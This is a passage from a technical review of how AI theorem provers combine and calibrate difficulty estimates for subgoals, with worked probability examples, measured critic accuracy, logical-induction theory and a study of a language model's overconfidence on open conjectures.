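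D = T × log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(d_n/T))

If the effort of proving a lemma with d operators grows as exp(d/T), D is the operator count of a single lemma that would take as much effort as all n together. With T = 1, ten lemmas of 8 operators each give a D of 10.3, while their maximum is 8 and their sum is 80.

### A test on recorded plans

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules in Quarry. They recorded whether each plan the language model proposed eventually led to a proof, then re-sorted the recorded plans under each rule, so every rule chose from the same plans. The table gives the number of theorems proved.

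| Rule | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 | Total of 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst lemma | 55 | 52 | 9 | 116 |
| Sum | 53 | 51 | 8 | 112 |
| No ranking | 51 | 49 | 7 | 107 |
| Mean | 50 | 49 | 6 | 105 |

The mean did worst, probably because easy lemmas can bring down the average even when one lemma is hard. A plan whose lemmas have difficulty scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.37, so it looks easier than a plan with two lemmas at 0.5.

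The worst-lemma rule beat the sum by only four theorems, and the comparison may have favoured it. The published training procedure fits the difficulty scores using the worst lemma in each plan, and sums of scores trained on pairs are somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also tested difficulty scores, not probabilities, so their result provides little evidence about whether multiplying probabilities works.

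### How wrong the product can be

The separate chances of proving several subgoals do not determine the chance of proving them all. They only limit it to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds. For subgoals with probabilities p₁ to p_n,

max(0, p₁ + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all proved) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_n)

| Subgoals | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
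| Ten at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Ten at 0.8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Ten at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The upper bound is the same as the worst-subgoal rule. Applying that rule to probabilities therefore assumes that the subgoals succeed or fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow. The assumption matters less when every subgoal is nearly certain to succeed, as in the last row.

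Ordinary proof steps can reach both ends of the range. To prove a = c by transitivity, a prover picks a middle term b and has to prove a = b and b = c. If a = c is true, b equals both a and c or neither, so the subgoals are both true or both false. Transitivity also reduces a ≤ c, for numbers, to a ≤ b and b ≤ c. If a ≤ c is true, at most one of these subgoals is false, which is a ≤ b if b is too small and b ≤ c if b is too large.

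Suppose the policy's choices of b make each subgoal true half the time, and the prover can prove every true one. The chance of proving both subgoals is then 0.5 for the equality and 0 for the inequality. Multiplying the subgoals' separate chances gives 0.25 in both cases.

Provers do check for one kind of dependence between subgoals, which is a shared blank still to be filled in. HyperTree Proof Search and Wang and colleagues' prover both keep subgoals together while they contain such blanks, and *LeanTree* (2025) describes a Lean tool that detects when goals share one. But once the prover has filled in b, the subgoals a ≤ b and b ≤ c no longer share a blank. The search can then treat them as separate goals, even though whether both are true still depends on the choice of b.

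The bounds also assume that all the probabilities refer to the same search. If two subgoals each need 600 expansions, the prover is certain to prove either one when it has 1,000 expansions for that subgoal alone, but it cannot prove both when they have to share 1,000.

### Small errors compound

Multiplying the estimates magnifies a consistent error, even when the subgoals are independent. If a critic rates each of ten subgoals 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, the product is 0.35 instead of 0.11. The search would then choose this plan over one with a single subgoal correctly rated 0.2, even though the single-subgoal plan is more likely to succeed.

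HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the values of all the open leaves in a partial proof, so combining ten subgoals is not unusual. Random errors partly cancel in a long product, but a general tendency to overrate goals compounds with each subgoal. If costs are added instead and every estimate is 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low, however many subgoals there are.

### Why subgoals of one proof are related

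Subgoals of the same proof often involve the same definitions. Quarry's plan for the theorem about removing a vertex from a graph has four lemmas, and three of them concern the graph after the removal. A prover that handles the definition of that graph badly will probably struggle with all three. Likewise, if several subgoals need a fact that is missing from the library, the prover may fail on all of them until it proves that fact.

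The prover's repeated mistakes can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model for eight complete proofs of this theorem, seven contained the same type error. The model had used the project's ≤ symbol for natural numbers, but the symbol refers to positive integers by default. A model that keeps making this mistake could fail on any lemma that compares natural numbers.

Subgoals may also depend on a common assumption that turns out to be false. Suppose that five subgoals all rely on an assumption with an 80% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the prover proves each subgoal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the assumption is false, the prover proves none of them. Each subgoal has a solvability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so multiplying the five solvabilities gives 0.72⁵, or 0.19. The actual chance of proving all five is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or 0.47.

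The outcome for one subgoal should then change the estimates for the rest. A proof of one shows that the assumption is true and raises the chance of proving each of the others from 0.72 to 0.90. A failure lowers it to 0.26. A critic that scores each subgoal separately leaves the others at 0.72 either way.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strongly the outcomes of subgoals in one proof depend on each other. *Prover Agent* (2025), which analyses when lemmas reduce the number of attempts needed, also assumes independence for simplicity. Researchers could measure the dependence by attempting every subgoal of many decompositions, with a fixed budget for each subgoal, and comparing the product of the subgoals' separate success rates with how often all the subgoals in a decomposition succeed. They would have to continue after the first failure, where provers normally stop because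 the decomposition has already failed.

### Independence as a default

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue that if we have probability estimates for two events and know nothing about how they are related, we should start with the product as our estimate that both occur, and revise it when we find a connection. To choose any other estimate, we would need a reason to expect the events to occur together more or less often than chance.

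The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. The events are not quite independent, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. The known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the revised estimate appears to match the counts.

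The same reasoning, applied to x and x + 1, predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account only for chance, not for the possibility that a new argument will overturn the independence assumption. The estimate of 0.35 for ten subgoals has the same limitation.

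They also give a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is 1. Treating all the gates as independent gives each of these two a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimate for the output is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 0.47. The two gates share an input, and the true probability is 0.25.

Christiano and colleagues cite a rule from the mathematician Terence Tao that treats events with a known connection as independent after accounting for their common cause. In the calculation for the five subgoals, we follow this rule by supposing that their common assumption is true before multiplying the five chances of 0.9.

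The approach has proved difficult to formalize in general. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments and giving the same answer regardless of the order of the arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. One of their attempts, which tracks selected correlations in a circuit, often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

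Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead us using only valid ones.

A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A prover would fail this test if it kept using the uncorrected product of the subgoal estimates even though, in its records, plans with many related subgoals succeed more often than that product implies.

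The presumption of independence only weakly supports the product rule in theorem proving. It applies when nothing is known about how events are related, but subgoals of one proof visibly share definitions and hypotheses. It also requires estimates to be revised, but back-propagation in HyperTree Proof Search never uses one subgoal's success or failure to update the estimate for a related subgoal.

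### Choosing the best-looking estimate

After combining the estimates within each decomposition, the search chooses among decompositions, which introduces another error. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose every plan has a true chance of 0.5, and the critic rates each one 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The ratings are right on average. With two plans, at least one gets 0.7 three quarters of the time, so the higher rating averages 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60.

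| Plans to choose from | Average of the highest rating | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The effect can also make the search choose a worse plan. If a ninth plan has a true chance of 0.6 and the critic rates it correctly, the search will still pick one of the other eight 99.6% of the time.

Choosing the highest-rated plan would not cause overestimation if the ratings were calibrated, so that plans rated 0.7 succeeded 70% of the time whatever the other plans' ratings. In the example, they succeed only half the time. A critic trained on outcomes may come close to calibration for goals like those in its training data, but a search can lead to unfamiliar goals, where its errors may be larger.

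When the estimates are costs, the search picks underestimates instead. In LEVER, an estimate that is too low can propagate up to the theorem, although the 1.85 margin for replacing a decomposition gives some protection.

The worst-subgoal rule has the opposite bias, making a decomposition look harder than it is. Suppose that two subgoals each need ten tactics and the critic independently predicts 8 or 12 for each with equal probability. The longer of the two predictions averages 11. Choosing the best tactic and then the worst subgoal produces errors in opposite directions, but they need not cancel.

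Repeated visits can correct an overestimate. In HyperTree Proof Search, if a plan is first rated 0.7 and the next four visits give an average of 0.5, its value falls to 0.54. Underestimates take longer to correct because the search seldom revisits plans that look bad, although the exploration bonus eventually sends it back to some of them.

More visits to a subgoal help less if they only add ratings from the same critic, which will probably overrate similar goals deeper in the search. Actual attempts to prove or disprove the subgoal provide independent evidence, and a proof or disproof settles its value. LEVER also uses how much effort earlier decompositions actually took to correct its estimate for the next one.

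## How accurate the estimates have been when measured

A critic whose estimates are far off can still raise a prover's solve rate if it ranks goals in roughly the right order, so a higher solve rate doesn't measure how accurate the estimates were. Researchers have compared predictions directly with outcomes for only a few of the provers in use since 2022.

| Prover | Prediction | Test sample | Result | What it measures |
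|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEVER | Cost of proving a goal | 64 goals | 34% in the right bin, 75% within one, too low by a factor of 1.53 on average | Size of error |
| LEVER | Length of the proof | 64 goals | 40% in the right bin, 89% within one, no systematic bias | Size of error |
| LeanProgress | Steps left | 2,820 states from proofs of one to five steps | 78.5% correct, mean error of 1.12 steps | Size of error |
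| Goedel-Code-Prover | Whether a program gets verified | Problems from Verina, a set of 189 | AUROC of 0.903 | Discrimination |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Which of two states is better | 6,510 pairs | 78.0% correct | Discrimination |

None of these results measures the calibration of a predicted probability.

### Cost and length in LEVER

Jain and colleagues set aside 20 Putnam problems for tuning LEVER. To test the language model's cost predictions, they took the 40 worked examples in the prompt from 12 of these problems and had the model predict costs for 64 goals from the other eight. They tested length predictions in the same way.

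The estimates put 22 of 64 goals (34%) in the right bin, while a random choice among the seven bins would be right 14% of the time. Always choosing the most common bin would also beat 14%, but Jain and colleagues don't report by how much. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 47%, and the true uncertainty is larger because goals from the same problem tend to resemble each other.

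The cost predictions were too low by a factor of 1.53, so a goal predicted to cost $0.10 typically cost about $0.15. The test probably covers only goals that LEVER managed to prove, because a goal without a proof has no final cost. If the unproven goals were harder than they looked, the true bias is larger. A bias that affects two plans equally cancels out when LEVER compares them. But LEVER also proves a goal directly, without splitting it further, if its predicted cost is low enough, so underestimates cause it to apply this rule to more expensive goals.

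Some error is unavoidable because the cost of proving the same goal varies between attempts. To measure this variation, Jain and colleagues attempted 162 other goals six times each. The standard deviation was 0.615 for log cost and 0.408 for log length, so a typical attempt differs from its goal's average by a factor of about 1.85 in cost and 1.5 in length.

We can use these figures to estimate how well any predictor could do. Suppose a predictor knew each goal's average log cost exactly, and individual attempts were normally distributed around it. Each bin covers a doubling of the cost, so a single attempt would often land in a neighbouring bin.

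| Predictor | Right bin | Within one bin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: LEVER's predictions | 34% | 75% |
| Cost: exact averages | 41% | 89% |
| Cost: exact averages divided by 1.53 | 34% | 82% |
| Length: LEVER's predictions | 40% | 89% |
| Length: exact averages | 55% | 98% |

The calculation ignores the open-ended bins at the top and bottom, which are easier to hit, so the real ceilings are probably somewhat higher. Even so, a score of 34% for cost looks much better against a ceiling of about 41% than against 100%. A predictor that was perfect apart from LEVER's bias would score about the same as LEVER on the first measure and somewhat better on the second. Multiplying every cost estimate by 1.53 might therefore remove much of the avoidable error.

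The length predictions have no such bias to correct, but their accuracy at choosing the right bin is further below the maximum possible. LEVER gives a length prediction the same weight as 0.32 real attempts, which implies a typical error of 0.72 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about two. If each test goal had only one recorded proof length, variation between attempts accounts for 32% of the squared error and the predictions themselves account for the other 68%.

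On the same assumption, LEVER gives these predictions slightly too little weight. Its formula should compare the spread between attempts with the error in predicting a goal's average, but the measured error of 0.72 already includes that spread. Subtracting the spread would raise the weight of a prediction from 0.32 attempts to 0.47.

### Steps left in LeanProgress

George and colleagues tested LeanProgress on states from proofs that ReProver had found, comparing the predicted number of remaining steps with the actual number. For proofs of one to five steps, the model was right 78.5% of the time, with a mean error of 1.12 steps.

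If "right" means the exact number, all of that error comes from the other 21.5% of predictions, which must be wrong by 5.2 steps on average. A prediction for a proof of at most five steps can't be more than five steps too low, so some of the wrong predictions must be large overestimates. A likely cause is that George and colleagues had removed most of the short proofs from the training data.

The mean error also looks less impressive beside a trivial rule. If the test set had equal numbers of proofs of each length from one to five, predicting "two steps remaining" at every step would give a mean error of 1.0. The comparison is unfair to LeanProgress because the rule is chosen with the knowledge that the proofs are short, and the rule would seldom be as precise. But it shows how much a few large misses can affect the average.

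These errors probably do little harm at LeanProgress's best setting, where the predicted number of steps has a weight of only 0.2. The scoring formula doubles the ratio of predicted to maximum steps, so with a maximum of 20 steps, an overestimate of five lowers a state's score by 0.2 × 2 × 5/20 = 0.1. Every test state lies on a successful path, so the test doesn't cover the more serious mistake of predicting a short proof for a dead end.

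### Ranking problems and ranking plans

Goedel-Code-Prover's decomposition score has an AUROC of 0.903, which means that, given one program the prover verified and one it did not, the score ranks the verified one higher about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues calculated this on Verina, where the prover verified 130 of the 189 programs. The score comes from counting operators, so the result shows that a simple count can predict success well, but not how accurate learned critics are.

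Li and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the raw score, before dividing by the size of the goal, whereas the score used in training measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the original goal. A short program can get a good raw score because it is short, even if the model splits its specification badly. Random tests also found counterexamples to 23 of Verina's specifications. If the calculation includes those problems, some of the discrimination may come from separating true specifications from false ones.

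A prover choosing a plan needs to compare decompositions of the same goal, but this test compares different programs. Suppose an easy program has two possible decompositions with raw scores of 10 and 15, and a hard program has two with scores of 200 and 300, where lower is better. The scores separate the two programs perfectly, but they rank the easy program's decompositions in the wrong order if only the one scoring 15 works. An AUROC calculated across programs would not reveal this mistake.

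Li and colleagues found the same relationship between score and success on their training problems, but they note that this does not show that the relationship generalises. The normalised score was zero for every pure-mathematics theorem they tried, so it cannot rank those theorems.

InternLM2.5-StepProver's pairwise test is closer to the comparisons made during a search, because both states in a pair come from the same theorem. But a search often involves choosing among many states, which is harder. If good and bad states have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a critic that scores the good state higher in 78% of pairs will rank one good state above seven bad ones only about 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

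Zhang and colleagues report how many theorems Quarry proved, but not how often its difficulty scores put a successful plan above a failed one. The number proved also depends on how many good plans the language model proposes. With one plan per goal, Quarry proved 77 of the 258 theorems. Sampling up to eight plans without ranking them raised this to 107, and ranking them raised it to 116, so most of the gain came from having more plans.

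Ranking also reduced the total number of calls to the language model from 785 to 720 on CoqGym100 and from 1,030 to 975 on Wigderson100. This suggests that the scores help Quarry avoid some bad plans, but it doesn't give an error rate. Zhang and colleagues could use their recorded plans to calculate one and to find how many theorems Quarry could have proved with a perfect ranking.

### The router and its oracle

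The router built by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues estimates the probability that the next attempt at a lemma will succeed. They publish the fitted weights but no AUROC or calibration error. The weights imply that most predictions are very low. The predicted probability is 0.8% for a lemma with average values of all three inputs. It rises to 2.1% if the lemma's errors are one standard deviation more diverse than average, and to 3.9% if all three inputs are one standard deviation above average.

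When successes are this rare, some common measures of accuracy are almost meaningless. If 1% of attempts succeed, a model that always predicts failure is right 99% of the time and has a calibration error of only one percentage point, but it would make the router give up on every lemma. A useful test would have to show whether attempts rated 4% succeed about five times as often as those rated 0.8%.

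Rögnvaldsson and colleagues compared the router with an oracle, a version given each lemma's success rate over its 64 stored attempts. They also tested oracles with random errors added to this rate. They did not test the predictions directly.

| Information about each lemma | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| True success rate | 71.9% |
| Success rate with errors of about two percentage points | 38.6% |
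| The real router's inputs | 28.2% |
| Success rate with errors of about three percentage points | 27.7% |

The router's errors may have a different pattern from the oracle's, so we can't conclude that its predictions are usually within three percentage points of the truth. For example, the router might be accurate for most lemmas and badly wrong for a few that take a lot of compute to prove.

The oracle also has information that no real predictor could have, because the simulation draws its attempts from the same 64 that determine the "true" rate. If a lemma really has a 1% chance of being proved per attempt, all 64 attempts will fail 53% of the time. The oracle's rate is then zero, so it stops at once, which is always correct in the simulation because none of the stored attempts can succeed. A predictor that gave the real chance of 1% could not rule out success. The gap between 28.2% and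 71.9% therefore overstates the possible savings from better predictions.

When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues used the router with a stronger prover, its predictions were too low because it had learned from the weaker one. To keep it from stopping too early, they had to test values of λ, the penalty on computation, up to 20 times smaller than the lowest positive value they used after retraining. Without retraining, the router still saved about three quarters as much as it did with retraining. Its estimates no longer worked as probabilities, but they were useful for deciding when to stop.

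Accuracy and usefulness also differ for the compute estimates. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues measure computation in output tokens, but the router saved more when its estimate counted both input and output tokens (28.2%) than when it counted output tokens alone (25.0%).

### Calibration

A literature search turned up no reliability diagram or calibration error for any theorem prover's critic. Lample and colleagues judged HyperTree Proof Search's critic only by solve rate, and Li and colleagues did the same for the critics in *HunyuanProver*. AlphaProof's value is a predicted proof length, so testing it would mean comparing predicted lengths with actual ones and separately counting the goals AlphaProof fails to prove.

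Researchers have measured how accurately other systems predict their own success. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) estimates the probability that a fixed policy will reach a target chosen by the user. With 30 bins, the average calibration error was 0.013 in the video game StarCraft 2 and 0.004 in Tamarisk, a simulation of invasive plant control. The policy did not change during the test, unlike a prover that keeps training.

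*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tests a critic for a language model that can call external tools. The critic predicts whether the model will succeed before it answers a question. After preliminary training on selected examples, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.043. It also separated questions that needed a tool from those the model could answer alone, with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC measures how well the critic distinguishes these two types of question, not how well it predicts success.

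Without the preliminary training, the critic gave almost every question a value of about 0.5, and its calibration error was 0.238. When every prediction is 0.5, the calibration error is the distance between 0.5 and the overall success rate.

These results show that a learned critic can be well calibrated on the task it was trained for. They don't establish whether a prover's critic is well calibrated, because a proof search produces many goals unlike those in human proofs and selects the ones with high ratings, which are more likely to be overestimates.

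### A test for a prover's critic

To test calibration, researchers would first have to define the event that the critic is supposed to predict. For HyperTree Proof Search, this could be "this version of Evariste proves the goal within 5,000 expansions". They would then freeze the policy, the critic and all search settings, run the prover on a set of theorems, and save the goals the critic rates. The sample should include goals that the search later abandoned, because successful paths contain only goals that the prover can prove.

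They would then attempt each sampled goal with the full budget and without using results from the original search. That way, no goal counts as a failure merely because the original search used its budget on other goals.

About 1,000 goals would be enough for a rough reliability diagram. With ten bins of 100 goals and one attempt per goal, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points for a bin in which 70% succeed. Most goals may have ratings near zero, so the bins should contain equal numbers of goals rather than cover equal ranges of ratings. Goals from the same theorem are related, so the margins should come from resampling whole theorems.

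Repeated attempts would show how much better the critic could become. Suppose it rates 100 goals 0.5 and the prover proves 50 of them in one attempt. The prover may have an even chance with each goal, or it may always prove the same 50 and never the rest. The critic is calibrated in both cases, but its estimates could be improved only in the second. If the prover made eight independent attempts at each goal, all eight outcomes would match for fewer than one goal in 100 on average in the first case, and for every goal in the second.

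In the first case, the prover's own randomness keeps any predictor's expected Brier score at 0.25 or higher. In the second case, a perfect predictor would score 0. Repeated attempts distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, just as they separate unavoidable spread from prediction error on LEVER's goals.

A single set of runs could also test several budgets. If researchers record how many expansions each proof took, a proof found after 3,000 expansions counts as a success for a budget of 5,000 but as a failure for 1,000. This works as long as a larger budget doesn't change how the search behaves. The ratings might match success rates at one budget but not at another, which would matter for HyperTree Proof Search because its critic learned from searches with varying budgets.

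Researchers could test the critic on unfamiliar mathematics by removing one subject, such as topology, from its training data and comparing its calibration on that subject with its calibration on familiar ones. Quarry's results are a reason to expect a difference. When Quarry ranked plans using only features of the written statements, it did worse on two of three benchmarks than it did without ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test theorems, but that may be only part of the explanation, since one of the two benchmarks comes from the same collection as the training data.

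Reports of a critic's accuracy should compare it with two simpler predictors. The first gives every goal the average success rate. The second converts the policy's log-probabilities into success rates, using a separate set of goals to fit the conversion. A critic that is no more accurate than the first has learned nothing about individual goals. If it is no more accurate than the second, the prover could use the converted log-probabilities instead of running the critic.

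Eight attempts at each of 1,000 goals would cost $800 at an average of $0.10 per attempt. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues already have 64 stored attempts for each lemma, so they may be able to compare the router's predictions with actual success rates without running the prover again.

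## Reading the estimates as degrees of belief in unproven statements

Critics mostly learn from whether a search found a proof, so a rating of 0.8 for a goal may describe only the prover's chance of success, not 80% confidence that the goal is true. A degree of belief stated as a probability is called a credence. Credences and chances of success follow different rules, and researchers can test a critic against some of these rules without proving anything.

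### Why probability theory leaves no doubt about theorems

Credences are normally supposed to obey the laws of probability, including the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the reasoner must give the claim probability 0.

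Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to answer 10%. The laws of probability likewise require a probability of 1 for the theorem n + k ≤ m + k and 0 for the false goal left by `clear h`, but a critic could assign the right probability to every goal only if it had already proved or disproved them all.

Probability theory was built for uncertainty about facts that thinking alone can't settle, such as how a coin landed. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty that more thinking would resolve, such as the value of a digit of π that hasn't been computed.

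Haim Gaifman proposed a weaker standard in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). It requires consistency only within a limited set of sentences, and only as far as the reasoner can deduce. Someone who can't derive the digit may then give the claim a probability of 0.1. But consistency alone doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem for similar proposals and try to solve it with their own theory.

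### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats credences as prices in a market that sells shares in every statement of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.80 corresponds to a credence of 0.8. Every day the market sets new prices, and a separate process publishes more theorems.

Traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings while many statements are still unsettled, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings have a lower limit but no upper limit. The market satisfies the logical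 induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never been more than $4.50 down. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader gains $0.50 a day without limit, and the prices therefore fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If a statement costs $0.40 and its double negation costs $0.55, the trader buys the first and sells the second. Both have the same truth value, so the trader keeps $0.15 either way, and can repeat the trade every day the gap remains.

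The criterion also explains why 0.1 is a better estimate than 0.9 for the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. If every such claim traded at $0.90, a trader could sell one share in each. About one claim in ten would be true, so the trader would gain an average of $0.80 per share. As long as no efficient method predicts the digits, the prices have to approach $0.10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one, and each day it finds prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

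In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) also models fair bets that people with limited computing power make on unproved statements. He notes that accepting mathematical claims based on a probability rather than a full proof would always involve some subjectivity.

### Calibration in the limit

Over time, the price of every theorem approaches $1 and the price of every disprovable statement approaches $0. The price of a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove ends up strictly in between. The limiting prices satisfy all the laws of probability.

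If an efficient method produces an endless series of theorems, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The calibration guarantee applies to any efficiently generated sequence of statements that are each provable or disprovable. Suppose the market's first required price is near $0.80 for infinitely many of them. The share of true statements among these then either converges to about 0.8 or keeps returning to about 0.8 without converging.

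The share of true statements among those given the same price may never settle if large groups of statements are true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every statement in a group depends on whether the same unpredictable digit of π is even. The right price for each statement is $0.50. But after a group of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements priced at $0.50 so far have been true, and the next group may reverse this. Subgoals of one theorem can also succeed or fail together, so even a good critic may look badly calibrated in a test that covers only a few theorems.

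None of these guarantees holds by a particular day. A market that set every price to zero for the first million days and then used the algorithm's prices would still satisfy the criterion. So no finite test can show whether a critic satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and it doesn't serve a critic's main purpose, which is to decide which statement to work on next. But the trades that would exploit bad prices suggest tests that researchers could already apply to real critics.

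### Four checks

We can treat a critic's ratings as share prices and ask whether a trader could make a guaranteed profit from them. The answer depends on when a share pays out. If the ratings are credences, a share pays $1 when the statement is true. If they are solvability estimates, it pays $1 only when the prover proves the statement within its budget.

Suppose a critic rates a goal 0.3 and its negation 0.2, and a trader can buy a $1 share in each statement at those prices. If a share pays out when its statement is true, the trader spends $0.50 on the pair and is certain to receive $1, so the ratings can't both be credences of a consistent reasoner. If a share pays out only when the prover proves its statement, the trader may receive nothing, because the prover may fail on both. Read as estimates of solvability, the ratings imply that the prover will settle half of such goals. These estimates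 would be inconsistent only if they added up to more than 1, since a consistent system can't prove both statements.

This check requires a second estimate, with the negated statement as the goal. The probability that HyperTree Proof Search's critic gives to UNPROVABLE can't replace it, because that probability is about the original goal.

The second check concerns competing answers, such as the 500 candidates that AlphaProof tried to disprove for a single olympiad problem. If exactly one is correct, credences in the 500 statements must add up to 1. If a critic gave each statement even 0.01, the total would be 5, and a trader could sell one share in each at those prices, collect $5, and pay out only $1. These ratings would also be wrong as solvability estimates, because the prover can prove at most one of the candidates.

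A reasoner's credence in "A and B" should never exceed its credence in A. Solvability can break this rule, because a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove. Let A be the statement that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, and B the statement that this sum is always n². Induction proves both together, because if the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

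With A alone, the induction hypothesis says only that the sum is some square k², and k² + 2n + 1 need not be a square. A prover that tries induction but never strengthens its goal would always prove "A and B" and never prove A, so accurate solvability ratings for that prover would be 1 for "A and B" and 0 for A.

The fourth check compares equivalent statements. A consistent reasoner who knows that two statements are equivalent gives them the same credence. Provers often do better on one version than on another. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts rewrite 30 problems so that they looked different but relied on the same mathematics. One problem asks for a proof that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the rewritten version asks for a proof that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Most of the models solved the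 original problems substantially more often than the rewritten ones.

An accurate solvability critic should rate some equivalent statements differently, because the prover may prove one more often than another. If the critic's ratings change when a variable is renamed, researchers can run the prover on both versions to see whether its success rate changes too. If the success rate stays the same, the difference in ratings is an error, whether the ratings are read as degrees of belief or as predictions of the prover's success.

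| Check | Credence in truth | Solvability |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | Ratings add up to 1 | Ratings add up to 1 or less, possibly almost 0 |
| Several answers, exactly one correct | Ratings add up to 1 | Ratings add up to 1 or less |
| "A and B" compared with A | Never higher | Can be higher |
| Two statements known to be equivalent | Same rating | Ratings can differ |

Passing these checks is not enough to make a rating informative. A critic that rated every statement 0.5 would fail only the check on competing answers. Nobody seems to have published results from such checks on a theorem prover's critic.

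### Language models' confidence in open conjectures

Researchers can also ask a language model how likely it is to solve a problem and compare its answer with whether it succeeds. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using differential equations. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, half of them little known and half moderately well known. It gave each a probability of success, then worked on them until September 1 with access to the literature, numerical tools and parallel copies of itself.

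Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, and five that did not pose a clear or faithful question. For two of those five, the model had correctly answered the statement as written by exploiting a missing condition. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, so it should have settled about 54. Lean checked all nine results, although some of the formal proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

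| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that rating every conjecture 0.5 would have scored. The estimates were better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures rated 0.75 or higher included four of the nine successes, while 17 chosen at random would have included about two.

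If we correct the overconfidence by replacing each stated probability with the share of conjectures settled in its row of the table, the Brier score falls to 0.083. Giving every conjecture the overall rate of 10.3% yields 0.093. The model's ratings therefore add only a little information to the overall rate, and using the same outcomes to correct and test the ratings makes the corrected score look better than it should.

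The nine successes also amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence, because one argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how much work went into each conjecture. The model may have done more work on those it rated highly, which would make its ranking look better than it is.

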